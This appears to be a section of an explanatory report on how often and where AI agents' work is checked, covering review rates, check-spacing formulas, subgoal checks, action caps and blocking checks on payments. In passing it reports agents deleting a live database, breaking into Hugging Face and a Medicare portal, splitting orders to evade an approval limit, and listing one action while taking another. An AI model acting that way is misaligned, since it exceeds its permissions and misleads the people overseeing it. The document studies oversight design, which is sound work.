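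Other details in the study suggest that reviewers weren't approving AI-written code without checking it. Compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge. The company seems to have avoided an obvious drop in quality while people examined much less of its code. Because automated review expanded at the same time, the study can't show how safe the reduced human review would have been on its own.

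Open-source projects can have little human review even without a company target. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter, found a smaller difference between AI and non-AI work. The human review rate for non-AI pull requests stayed at about 80%, and the median gap between AI and non-AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap.

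The same study found much less human review of pull requests from a group it calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. The share that a human reviewed fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any use of AI, so agents can't explain all of the shortfall. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for everyone, which suggests that reviewers paid less attention even where the review rate held up.

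### Should a person approve every decision?

Matt Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, thinks requiring a person to approve every decision is the wrong control. In *The red flag for AI?* (Palmer, 2026), he compares it to a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. The comparison fits the illustrative firm quite well. If its six reviewers had to approve every action, the agents could take only 1,080 actions a day, about 1% of what they do now.

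Palmer would rely on testing before deployment, live monitoring and circuit breakers that halt a system when it goes wrong. He still wants competent, independent people with the authority to change outcomes, but would apply those requirements to the oversight system as a whole. An independent AI model could do much of the reviewing. For a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, he would keep a person who can hear the case and change the result.

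Data protection regulators take the opposite view. Their international forum, the Global Privacy Assembly, said in a 2025 resolution quoted by Palmer that human oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them. Palmer replies that the main danger peculiar to AI is the same error repeated at scale, and that a circuit breaker controls this better than a person does. Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading support him. But a circuit breaker can't help when the first wrong action does all the damage, as when Replit's agent deleted a live database. Palmer's exception for decisions about individuals doesn't clearly cover that case, so it would have to be wider.

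In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) accept that constant approval breeds habit and superficial consent. They would instead ask for human attention before a change when it is consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when it affects people other than the user. Developers seem to say little about where they put such checkpoints. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public papers and documents about agents and could clearly see the placement in only six.

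Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are less willing to accept weak human review as a given. They argue that developers have built agents around the agents' needs and left people to cope. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging a fast stream of plans, tool calls and explanations. The more the agent does, the less practice users get at the work they are supposed to judge, so that, in the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also worry about a feedback loop in which developers train agents on tired users' approvals and so reward work that is easy to approve.

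Mitchell and colleagues propose redesigning both the agents and the job of overseeing them. An agent could present related work in one finished batch instead of sending separate prompts, or ask reviewers to record their view before it shows its recommendation. Employers could plant known errors, rotate staff, enforce breaks, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise.

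Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike the extra friction and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test the full set of measures on people overseeing agents. Some of the measures would also reduce how many items each person can review. If better review took the illustrative firm's staff twice as long, each person would handle 90 items a day and reviewing every action would take 1,112 people. The proposal therefore works only if people review far fewer things, which Mitchell and colleagues seem to accept when they call expert attention scarce and suggest limits within which an agent may act alone.

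Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, argues instead for outlawing large swarms of them, because a human in the loop can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten" (*It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport, 2026). He cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as an example of what happens with larger groups. He also considers letting agents monitor one another, but notes that researchers at Google DeepMind, who favour this, admit that how to do it is still unsolved.

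Davenport gives no measurement to support the number ten, and the number of agents is a poor guide to a reviewer's workload. A single agent that takes 1,000 actions a day produces more than five times what one person at the illustrative firm can review. A limit on agents makes more sense as a way to control how they interact. Nine agents can form 36 pairs, while the 1,200 in the Hugging Face case could form more than 700,000. Messages between those 1,200 agents were a large part of what went wrong. But if a firm kept to nine agents and let them run faster, they would still take more actions than its reviewers could check, so the firm would also need a limit on actions.

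## Working out how far apart checks may be

The illustrative firm can't have people review every action, so some actions will run between checks. The firm can decide how many by limiting the chance that anything goes wrong between two checks, or by comparing the cost of checking with the cost of finding an error late. Both methods give a number of actions, which the firm can convert to minutes once it knows how fast its agents work.

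### A limit on the chance of error

Li and colleagues start from p, the lowest probability that an action is correct when every action since the last check was correct. A stretch of L actions is then entirely correct with a probability of at least p^L. The firm chooses τ (the Greek letter tau), the probability it wants for a fully correct stretch. The largest spacing that meets this target is

L* = floor(ln τ ÷ ln p)

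where ln is the natural logarithm and "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. In Li and colleagues' example, p is 0.95 and τ is 0.5. The division gives 13.5, so the spacing can be at most 13 actions. A stricter target of 0.9 would cut it to 2, while agents with a p of 0.99 could go 68 actions at the original target.

Ten of the illustrative firm's 100,000 daily actions are harmful, so its p is 0.9999. If it wants at least a 99% chance of no harmful action between one check and the next, τ is 0.99 and it needs a check every 100 actions, or 1,000 checks a day.

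The formula works even if errors are related, because p is already conditional on the earlier actions. But p has to hold in every situation the agents meet, which is harder to establish than an average. Even to be 95% confident that the average is at least 0.9999, the firm would need to review at least 30,000 actions in a row without finding a harmful one, because agents with a p of exactly 0.9999 and unrelated errors would have about a 5% chance of producing such a run. One person reviewing 180 actions a day would need about 167 working days to review that many.

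The target also covers only one stretch, and the risk adds up over many. Let q be the lowest probability that a check finds and corrects an error that is there. Over m checks, the probability R that at least one of them leaves an error in place is

R ≤ 1 − [p^L + (1 − p^L) × q]^m

The bracketed term is the chance that a stretch ends up correct, either because nothing went wrong or because the check repaired the error. For a task of 100 actions with p at 0.95, q at 0.99 and a check every 13 actions, Li and colleagues get a bound of 3.83%. With the same q, the bound for the illustrative firm is about 9.5% for one day and 95% for 30 days. So even with a 99% target for each stretch and checks that repair 99% of errors, the firm can't rule out an uncorrected error within the month.

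The bound shouldn't be used to choose between schedules. A single check at the end of the same 100 actions gives a bound of only 0.99%, which makes fewer checks look safer. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 3.83% includes any check that leaves an error in place, even if a later check repairs it. The lower figure also assumes that the final check can still repair 99% of errors after all 100 actions, which seems optimistic.

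### Balancing the cost of checks and errors

The reliability limit is the same whether an error costs a dollar or a million. Inspection theory, a branch of reliability engineering, brings in the costs. It deals with machines whose failures stay hidden until someone looks. In the standard model, as *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* sets it out, each check has a cost, and so does each unit of time between a failure and its detection. Counting actions instead of time adapts the model to agents:

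- c is the cost of one check.
- p_f is the probability that an action starts a *fault*, an error that keeps causing harm until someone finds it.
- k is the cost of the fault for each later action until then.
- N is the spacing.

Each action bears its share of a check, c/N. On average a fault starts about halfway between two checks, so roughly N/2 more actions follow before the next one. Nakagawa and Yasui (1979), in *Approximate Calculation of Inspection Policy with Weibull Failure Times*, used the same halfway approximation for machines. They concluded from a numerical example that it would work in practice for any Weibull distribution, a family that includes machines that fail more often as they age. Adding the two costs gives

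cost per action ≈ c/N + p_f × k × N/2

Wider spacing lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which happens at

N* = √(2c ÷ (p_f × k))

Suppose a check costs the illustrative firm $2, one action in 10,000 starts a fault, and a fault costs $4 for each later action. The best spacing is then 100 actions, or one check about every 86 seconds.

| Spacing | Checks a day | Cost of checks | Cost of faults | Total a day (illustrative firm) |
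|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | $20,000 | $200 | $20,200 |
| 50 | 2,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 200 | 500 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $200 | $20,000 | $20,200 |

Both methods give 100 only because of the numbers in the example. If a check cost $8, the cheapest spacing would be 200 and the reliability limit would still be 100. If the agents became ten times as reliable, the reliability limit would rise to 1,005 actions but the cheapest spacing only to 316. A firm that has a reliability target and wants to keep costs down should use the shorter of the two.

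The firm doesn't need to find the cheapest spacing exactly. Doubling or halving it adds only 25% to the total cost, and because the spacing depends on the square root of the fault rate, the firm would have to misjudge that rate by a factor of four to be off by that much. Dasgupta and Mandal (2008), in *Estimation of Process Parameters to Determine the Optimum Diagnosis Interval*, warn factories of "huge economic penalties" from poor estimates, which is right when the mistake is large. If the firm thought faults were 100 times rarer than they are, it would space its checks ten times too far apart and pay about five times as much as it needed to. A mistake of that size is quite possible with a new agent that has no track record.

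A similar rule has done well in a test with a current AI model. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that, when a check fails, go back to the last successful check and redo the whole stretch. A fault then means redoing a full stretch instead of half of one, so the 2 disappears from the formula. At the illustrative firm's prices, the spacing would be 71.

Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps, and it got about 4.9% of the steps wrong. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 times the work of a step. Their model predicted that, of the spacings they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would take the least total work, and the measurements agreed each time. But a program that made no mistakes did the checks, and the steps were arithmetic, which an agent can redo without harming anyone, unlike some purchase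 orders.

### Why faster agents need more frequent checks

Neither formula includes time. If the firm's agents become ten times as fast, with the same risk and harm per action, the right spacing is still 100 actions. The agents take those 100 actions in 8.6 seconds instead of 86, so the firm has to check ten times as often by the clock. If it kept checking every 86 seconds, 1,000 actions would pass between checks and the cost per action would rise from 4 cents to about 20.

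The result holds only if the risk per action stays the same. If harm instead builds up by the hour, as it might with a wrong price on a public website, agents that work ten times as fast do a tenth of the harm per action, and the cheapest spacing grows to 316 actions, or 27 seconds. The spacing is the same if the harm per action is unchanged but faults arrive by the hour, for example because suppliers change their price lists. If both faults and harm depend on elapsed time rather than the number of actions, the firm can keep its 86-second schedule at any speed.

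In the standard model, a machine fails after some time in use and then loses money for every hour that the failure goes unnoticed. Both the failure and the loss depend on time, so it makes sense to schedule checks by the calendar. An agent that makes mistakes by acting, and does more damage with each further action, needs checks after a set number of actions.

### Where the assumptions fail

Dasgupta and Mandal give a small factory example in which an inspector looks at every tenth item. The machine starts making defective items at number 17, but some later items are still good, including number 20, so the inspector doesn't find a defect until number 30. The machine makes four more items before anyone can stop it. Of the 17 items made after the first defective one, three are due to the wait for the next inspection, ten to that inspection finding nothing, and four to the delay in stopping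 the machine. The cost formula covers only the three made during the wait.

Checks that miss faults should be closer together. If a check has a miss rate r and its misses are independent, the cheapest spacing is multiplied by √((1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)). For the illustrative firm, this gives a check every 90 actions at a miss rate of 10% and every 58 at 50%. At 86.4%, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through, it would be every 27.

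Deeb and Hryniewicz (2004), in *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval*, calculated similar effects for factory production runs. In one of their examples, raising the miss rate from 1% to 10% shortened the best interval by about 7%. When investigating a false alarm cost ten times as much as a check, raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% lengthened the best interval by about 18%.

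If checks can miss a failure, spacing them evenly isn't the best schedule, even when the failure rate is constant. *Inspection Policies with Imperfect Inspections* (1990) credits Sengupta with proving this. Presumably this is because a pass from an unreliable check leaves some chance that a fault is already there, so the next check should come sooner.

The correction for misses helps only if a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. A reviewer who doesn't know that a supplier has changed its prices will pass the same wrong order at every check. Li and colleagues prove that some errors leave no trace in the agent's own record, so checks of that record alone can't catch them, however closely spaced.

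Error rates aren't constant either. Even in their arithmetic test, Zhao and colleagues found that the rates "vary sharply across chain states", so some points in a task were much harder than others. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which a model's earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, although a model that reasoned before answering stayed relatively stable. The firm can allow for this variation by using the agents' lowest p in the reliability limit, but the checks will then be closer together than most of the work needs.

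A schedule can also vary the gap between checks according to the risk of each step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) place checks by comparing the time a user needs to confirm the work so far with the time needed to find an error later and redo the steps after it. In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. After a check on the first step, the plan that takes the least time is to check after the second, third and fifth steps, so one check covers both the fourth and fifth.

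Zhou and colleagues tested their method with 48 people who supervised simulated agents. Most of them (81%) preferred the calculated checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. This is good evidence against checking only at the end. The study didn't compare the calculated schedule with evenly spaced checks, so it doesn't show that the calculated schedule is better than those.

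The illustrative firm could get some of this benefit by sorting its actions into two groups. Suppose half of its ten daily faults start in just 5,000 risky actions, such as orders from new suppliers, and each fault affects only later actions of the same kind. The firm should check after every 32 risky actions and every 138 of the others. Its total cost would fall by about 15%, and it would run fewer checks.

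The formula also assumes that a check costs the same however many actions it covers. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the cost grows in proportion to the stretch, the best spacing is a single action, because checking less often saves nothing. A person who spent 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each of 100 actions would need almost four and a half hours, far more work than $2 would pay for. For $2, the firm therefore has to check the result of the whole stretch, for example by comparing the orders placed with the price lists and warehouse stock.

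Harm may grow faster than the number of actions, especially if an agent bases later decisions on earlier mistakes. Suppose a fault costs $200 after 50 actions, as in the original example, but the cost rises with the square of the number of actions. The cheapest spacing would then be about 72. The firm would also have less room for error, because doubling the spacing would quadruple the average damage from a fault.

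Finally, however close together the checks are, they can't limit the damage from the first wrong action, as when Replit's agent deleted a database. If the first wrong action in each fault costs $5,000, the firm loses $50,000 a day from its ten daily faults, however often it checks afterwards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to check agents, notes that a system can reject a bad plan before the agent starts, provided the whole plan exists by then. Li and colleagues also ask for automatic safeguards where the consequences come too fast for people to step in.

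### When a check takes longer than the gap

Suppose the illustrative firm's $2 check takes two minutes, and the agents need one every 86 seconds. A single human or automated reviewer working around the clock would finish only 720 of the 1,000 daily checks. The backlog would grow by 280 checks each day.

With two reviewers always on duty, every check can start on schedule. The result still arrives two minutes later, and the agents take 139 more actions in the meantime unless they wait for it. With ten faults a day at $4 per action, this delay costs about $5,600 a day, more than the $4,000 the firm pays for the checks and the faults that occur between them. Changing the spacing of the checks wouldn't reduce this cost. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), a paper on hidden errors in long computations, similarly finds that the square-root formula holds approximately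 however long detection takes.

A faster check would reduce the workload and the delay. In an experiment reported in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), an AI model took 3.16 seconds to judge an answer to a maths problem, and comparing the answer with the correct one was about 10,000 times faster. The firm's agents would take fewer than four actions in 3.16 seconds, though judging a purchase order may well take longer than judging a maths answer.

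A faster check can make up for a high miss rate. If a perfect check runs after every 100 actions and takes two minutes, an average of 189 actions follow a fault before the result arrives. If a check at the same interval takes ten seconds but misses half of all faults, the average is about 162. The faster check is better only if a miss on one check doesn't make a miss on the next more likely, because a fault that it always misses would continue indefinitely.

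The firm could instead space the checks further apart, to one every 139 actions, which one reviewer could manage. The cost of checks and faults would rise only from $4,000 to about $4,200 a day, not counting the two-minute delay. But the chance of a fully correct stretch would fall to 98.6%, below the 99% target. The reviewer would also have no spare time, so any check that took longer than usual would start a queue.

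If the target is fixed and there is no money for a second reviewer, the agents have to slow down. A *rate limit* caps the number of actions they can take in a given time. At 100 actions every two minutes, they could take 72,000 a day, 28% fewer than now. Paying for 280 fewer checks would save the firm $560 a day, or 2 cents for each action it gives up. Unless the actions are worth very little, a second reviewer is probably the better choice.

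A rate limit lets the agents continue during the check. If they have to stop and wait for each result, they manage only about 42,000 actions a day. A *hold* slows the agents less because it delays the effects of their actions instead of the agents themselves. For example, the firm's software could keep each order in an outbox for three and a half minutes, long enough for the agents to finish the stretch and for the check to clear it. With two reviewers, the agents could then work at full speed. A hold suits many orders and payments, but not actions whose results the agents need straight away, such as a request for a quote.

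The firm can also restrict what the agents may do. If it capped the size of orders so that a fault cost $1 per later action instead of $4, the cheapest spacing would double to 200 actions, or 173 seconds, which leaves enough time for each check. The reliability limit would still be 100 actions, because smaller orders are no more likely to be correct. The wider spacing therefore works only if the firm would accept more errors in exchange for cheaper ones.

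Keeping the agents' work separate also reduces the cost of the delay during checks. Suppose the firm has 20 equally busy agents, and a fault in one can't affect the others. Each agent takes 100 actions in about 29 minutes, and only seven during a two-minute check. The firm still needs 1,000 checks a day and two reviewers, but the delay costs about $280 a day instead of $5,600. This saving disappears if all 20 agents share a price list, because a mistake in the list can affect all of them.

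### How long until a fault becomes dangerous

Engineers who design protection for industrial equipment start from the time they have to prevent an accident. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic standard for it is IEC 61508, and Part 4 (IEC, 2010) defines the term *process safety time*. As quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, this is the time between a potentially dangerous failure and the moment "by which action has to be completed" to prevent the dangerous event. For example, if a large motor starts to spin too fast, the protection system has to detect this and bring the motor to a safe state within that time.

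EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, adds that the protection should respond quickly enough "under worst case conditions". The cost formula uses the average wait for a check, half the gap. Process safety time has to cover the full gap, the check itself and the stop:

longest gap between checks = process safety time − time for the check − time to stop

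Suppose the example firm can cancel a wrong order until the supplier ships it, ten minutes after receiving it. If the check takes two minutes and cancelling takes one, the gap between checks can be up to seven minutes, so the 86-second schedule is safe. If the supplier ships after three minutes, no time is left for a gap. The firm then needs a faster check or has to check each order before sending it, even if the cost formula gives a longer gap.

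Some of the process safety time may pass before a monitor has anything to react to. An article in the trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) subtracts from it the time a plant takes to drift from the initial failure to the reading that triggers the protection. If the illustrative firm's monitor raised an alarm only after a fault had cost $2,000, 500 actions would happen first, taking more than seven minutes. Less than three of the supplier's ten minutes would remain, which is too little for the three minutes that checking and cancelling take.

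The supplier's ten-minute limit stays the same however fast the firm's agents work, but the firm reaches other limits sooner as the agents speed up. Suppose a fault takes $4 from the firm's account with each action, and payments to every supplier fail once $50,000 has gone. The firm then has to find the fault within 12,500 actions, which the agents complete in three hours at their current speed and in 18 minutes at ten times that speed.

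## Checks at each goal and subgoal

If the example firm checked its agents after every 100th action, some checks would come halfway through a negotiation with a supplier, when a reviewer has little to judge. The proposal would instead tie checks to the work, so that they come when an agent is about to change its goal.

### The procedure

Before starting a new subgoal, the agent writes down what the subgoal should achieve and what it requires, such as a tool or a sum of money. A reviewer, either a person or a program, checks the subgoal against the goal the firm authorised and the firm's limits. The agent then proceeds, revises the subgoal or waits.

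Suppose the firm has authorised an agent to buy packing tape for up to $5,000 from its approved suppliers. If the next subgoal is to get three quotes from those suppliers, the agent can proceed. If the subgoal is to order from a cheaper supplier that isn't on the list, the agent has to revise the subgoal. If it's to order today because the agent expects prices to rise soon, and the reviewer can't tell whether they will, the agent waits until someone finds out.

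*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on agents that rely on stored information, separates revising from waiting in much the same way. Its agent must replan when a fact its action depends on has probably changed. It holds back when it can't act safely and no further check would be worth making, for example because nobody can verify the fact.

The reviewer also has to review the subgoal that just ended. The limit of 100 actions between checks makes sense only if each check can find errors in the preceding actions, and a reviewer who reads only the next subgoal won't find any. Each check is therefore both a blocking check on the next subgoal and an after-the-fact review of the last one.

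*StructAgent* (2026), a design for agents that operate a computer through its screen, includes such a look back. When the agent's planner marks a subgoal complete, a verifier checks this against the current screen, without access to the planner's reasoning. At the firm, the reviewer would look for three quotes in the inbox instead of relying on the agent's report that they had arrived.

An agent could also get stuck proposing one bad subgoal after another. To prevent this, *VReAct* (2026) limits the number of rejections at each level of a plan. When the agent reaches the limit, it stops and names the level that failed. The firm could allow three rejections and then hand the case to a person.

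### Why a change of aim is a good time to check

At the illustrative firm, each subgoal covers about 50 actions. A reviewer can catch a wrong subgoal by reading a sentence or two and prevent all of those actions, which would be misguided even if the agent carried them out perfectly.

Checks along the way also save the most time when the agent makes its error early. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, these checks cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early in the task and by only about 2% when it came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation took people 38% less time on average than checking only at the end, because they had fewer steps to consider.

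People may also examine aims more carefully than single steps, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested checks at subgoals in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, using three AI models on simulated apps, household chores and science experiments. Their agent checks a subgoal when adopting it, after a failed action and after an important change in the agent's surroundings. Each check covers whether the subgoal serves the overall task and whether it's possible yet.

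In one task, an agent had to settle the cost of a shared dinner through a payment app, and its first request failed because it hadn't logged in. The check found that the subgoal was right but not yet possible, so the agent logged in first and then completed the task. A standard agent with the same model kept trying variations of the failed requests until it ran out of steps.

Liu and colleagues also ran their system without the checks. The version with checks did better in all 12 comparisons, by 0.6 to 11.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that the checks help agents finish their work, but weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers counted completed tasks, not harmful actions. They also removed all three kinds of check together, so the result doesn't show how much the checks on new subgoals contributed. The model checked its own subgoals, so it could approve its own mistakes.

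With the smallest of the three models, the full system processed 6% more text than a standard agent on household chores and 144% more on science experiments.

### Sending only the critical subgoals to a person

*The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2021) starts from an agent that forms one subgoal at a time. If its goal is to make a cup of tea, it first decides to fill the kettle. After filling it, the agent looks at the situation again and decides to switch the kettle on.

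A person could approve every subgoal before the agent pursues it. Spielberg and Azaria say this guarantees that the agent never pursues a harmful one, but that it takes all of the person's attention even though most subgoals are harmless. For example, a household robot that asked for permission every 30 seconds while making dinner would save its owner little or no effort.

One proposal is to score the *criticality* of each subgoal, meaning its potential for harm, from 0 to 1. Only subgoals that score above a threshold would go to a person. The score can err on the side of caution. Adding detergent to the laundry may score as high as adding it to a salad, because detergent is dangerous. The person then has to answer an unnecessary question about the laundry, but the scoring model doesn't need to understand human values well enough to tell the two apart.

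A subgoal can get a high score for three reasons:

- It combines a destructive verb with a valuable object. Smashing a laptop would score high, and smashing a banana might score low.
- It involves a dangerous object, such as detergent.
- It involves something on the owner's list of special people and things. Putting a baby on the balcony contains no alarming words, but it could be very harmful in freezing weather.

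The overall score could be the highest of the three or a weighted sum.

To train the model, people would write actions from the agent's setting, such as a household, and rate them on a five-point scale. To set the threshold, the developers would ask several people whether each action in a collection should require permission, and go by the majority. They would then choose the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of the actions that need permission.

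People could correct the agent as they use it. If they reject a subgoal, they can suggest another or ask the agent for one, and the agent can ask what it should learn from the rejection. In one imagined conversation, an owner complains that the robot didn't ask before putting the cat into the fridge. The robot offers to lower the threshold or improve the scores, and the owner adds the cat to the special list.

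Spielberg and Azaria proposed this idea but did not build or test a criticality model, leaving specific models to a later paper. Current language models can surely tell laundry from salad, so a criticality score could now be based on more than individual words.

The claimed guarantee for checking everything holds only if the person never approves a harmful subgoal, and participants in Yan's experiment approved many actions that overreached. The threshold, which catches 95% of the cases that need permission, also lets the other 5% go ahead without a question. If 400 of the illustrative firm's daily subgoals needed a person's permission, about 20 would proceed without it.

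Later studies have tested parts of the idea, with mixed results. In Yan's experiment, people who got fewer prompts blocked less overreach, but in Turan's simulation, the simulated reviewer, who tired over time, did better with fewer actions to judge. Both studies dealt with single actions, so they provide little evidence about scoring subgoals. Liu and colleagues did check subgoals, but did not send any to a person.

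*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a much simpler rule for an assistant planned for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The assistant could read data freely, but an operator would have to confirm any command that changes something. This rule is crude, but applying it doesn't require training a model.

### When people want an agent to check in

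A criticality score determines which subgoals need a person's permission. People may also want to hear from an agent at other times, such as when it reaches a milestone. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals with extensive AI experience to write two briefs for a project lasting several months, one for a colleague and one for an AI. The briefs for the AI were about twice as long, averaging 346 words compared with 175.

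About half the participants told the AI when to check in. One wanted a daily update on what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next, plus an immediate message if it was uncertain. Another told it to wait for approval of the search criteria before starting a literature search. Participants worried that an AI would "steamroll right ahead" where a colleague would stop and think. Some also wanted to slow it down so they could keep up.

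Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI should check in when it reaches a milestone or runs into an ambiguity, but not so often that it becomes a burden. The end of a subgoal is a natural milestone. Checking in about ambiguities is also useful because they can arise halfway through a subgoal, but the agent has to recognise them. A daily update may be enough for a research project, but the illustrative firm's agents would take 100,000 actions between updates.

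The participants all came from the researchers' own institution, and they wrote the briefs without running them. Petridis and colleagues haven't tested their suggestions either. People may also misjudge where they need to check. Many participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues thought filling a shopping cart was trivial and expected few checks, but agents often made mistakes doing it.

### Why the firm also needs a cap

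At 180 reviews per person per day, the illustrative firm could check at each goal with two people or at each subgoal with 12.

| Where the firm checks | Checks a day | Reviewers on duty | Average actions between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each goal | 200 | 2 | 500 |
| Each subgoal | 2,000 | 12 | 50 |

Only the subgoal checks meet the limit of 100 actions that follows from the firm's 99% reliability target. But waiting for the 12 reviewers would also slow the agents down. If 20 equally busy agents share the work, each starts about 100 subgoals a day. At 2 minutes and 40 seconds per review, the waiting would add almost four and a half hours to each agent's daily work, even if a reviewer were always free.

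Criticality scores could reduce human work by letting one person review only the most critical 9% of subgoals, or 180 a day. But if all the others went ahead unchecked, as Spielberg and Azaria propose, the average gap between checks would grow to about 556 actions, longer than with a check at each goal. To keep the gap at 50 actions, the firm would need software with a low miss rate to check every subgoal, as well as a person to judge the critical ones.

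Some subgoals can also be much longer than the average of 50 actions. Suppose 1,900 of the day's subgoals take 40 actions each and the other 100 take 240 each. The average is still 50, but 24% of all actions belong to subgoals that exceed the limit. The chance that all 240 actions in a long subgoal are correct is about 97.6%, below the 99% target.

The firm therefore also needs a cap, so that a check happens at each new subgoal or after 100 actions, whichever comes first. In this example, the cap adds two checks to each long subgoal, or 200 a day, and the firm needs a thirteenth reviewer. Even if the subgoals were much longer, the cap couldn't add more than 1,000 checks a day, because each extra check requires another 100 actions.

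The agent's harness should keep the count, so that the cap doesn't depend on the agent's own tally. When an agent reaches the cap, the reviewer compares its work so far with the subgoal it stated, and the agent continues only if the two still match.

*OperAItor* (2026), a design for agents that help run chemical plants, has a much tighter cap of three commands per plan. Software checks that the plant's control system can accept the commands and returns faulty plans for correction. A plan can pass this check and still fail to fix the plant. A cap only determines when a check happens, so the firm still has to make sure the check tests for the right things.

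### Hard cases

Several harmless subgoals can add up to a harmful plan. Suppose a manager must approve any order over $10,000, and an agent splits a $27,000 order into three subgoals of $9,000 each. A reviewer who checks them one at a time may pass all three. If the agent forms its subgoals as it goes, nobody can review the whole plan beforehand. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that checks made during the work can't cover actions the agent hasn't generated yet.

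The best solution is to show the reviewer everything the agent has done towards the same goal, with running totals. The second order would then already exceed the $10,000 limit. A reviewer who reread the full list of subgoals at every check would read 11,000 a day instead of 2,000, so software is better suited to the job than a person. The list still wouldn't reveal a plan that agents had spread over several goals, so the firm should also keep some totals across all its agents, such as the amount they have ordered from each supplier.

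An agent can also pursue an acceptable subgoal by harmful means. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was researching medical spending, and a reviewer would probably have approved that aim. The firm can rule out some methods in advance through the agent's permissions, but a person or a program has to check the actions themselves for the rest. In *CAST* (2026), a method for training agents, an AI verifier judges each action before the agent takes it and sends bad ones back to the agent with reasons.

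*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) describes an arrangement that requires less reading, in which the verifier sees summaries in place of some steps and can request the full steps behind a summary. But it has to know which summary to doubt, and by then the agent has finished the task. Subgoal checks can reduce the number of bad actions, but they don't replace checks on the actions themselves.

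Agents don't write down some subgoals, and they may also say one thing and do another. Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use real agents, and the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. In one case, the agent listed July 4 as the start date of a trip, but the screen showed July 9.

The firm can rely less on such statements if it ties permissions to the approved subgoal. While an agent is collecting quotes, it could send e-mails but not make payments, so an unstated plan to pay someone would fail. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which developers declare what the agents may do and software outside the agents enforces it. Permissions can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to use, for example by leaking the firm's prices by e-mail. A reviewer has to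 read the e-mails to catch that, and the cap ensures this happens within 100 actions.

When an agent passes a subgoal to another agent, the limits on it may get lost. An instruction to get quotes from approved suppliers might reach the next agent as "get quotes". Zhu and Cai find that Agent2Agent, an open standard for exchanging tasks between agents, makes it easier for agents to work together but doesn't make the delegation trustworthy. Li and colleagues discuss a collection of 1,642 records of agents working in groups, in which misalignment between agents was one of three broad types of failure. They recommend checks at handoffs between agents, among other places.

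Whenever one agent hands work to another, the firm should treat that work as a new subgoal. The reviewer should compare the subgoal with the goal that the firm authorised, not with the first agent's version of it, and the second agent should get no permissions that the first one lacked. All the agents working on a subgoal should also share one cap on the number of actions they can take before a check. If an agent and its three helpers could each take 100 actions, together they could take 400 before the first check.

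Luo and Leon-Garcia propose routing messages between agents through a software layer that enforces rules and keeps records. They have built a prototype of selected parts of their design. Such a layer can't control a supplier's agent, so the firm has to limit what it sends to that agent and check what comes back.

People may also disagree about what counts as a new subgoal. If an agent describes the whole job as one subgoal, "restock the warehouse", it gets far fewer checks than if it lists ten. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test for agents that use computers, has a workable rule that a subgoal has one objective, needs only one app and is either complete or not. The firm could add that each subgoal involves only one supplier. Some cases will remain unclear, but the cap still requires a check after at most 100 actions.

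It matters more whether an agent has chosen a new subgoal or changed the goal. Li and colleagues argue that only the person or institution with authority over a goal may revise it, although an AI system can advise them. The firm's reviewer could therefore approve a different brand of packing tape, but would have to send a proposal for a year-long supply contract to the manager who authorised the purchase.

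## Checks before payments and other actions that are hard to undo

Even with a cap of 100 actions between checks, an agent can pay a fraudster right after a check. The next check may detect the payment, but it can't recover the money. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after a payment "records consent too late". The illustrative firm therefore needs blocking checks on payments, however often it checks other actions.

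### Why payments suit blocking checks

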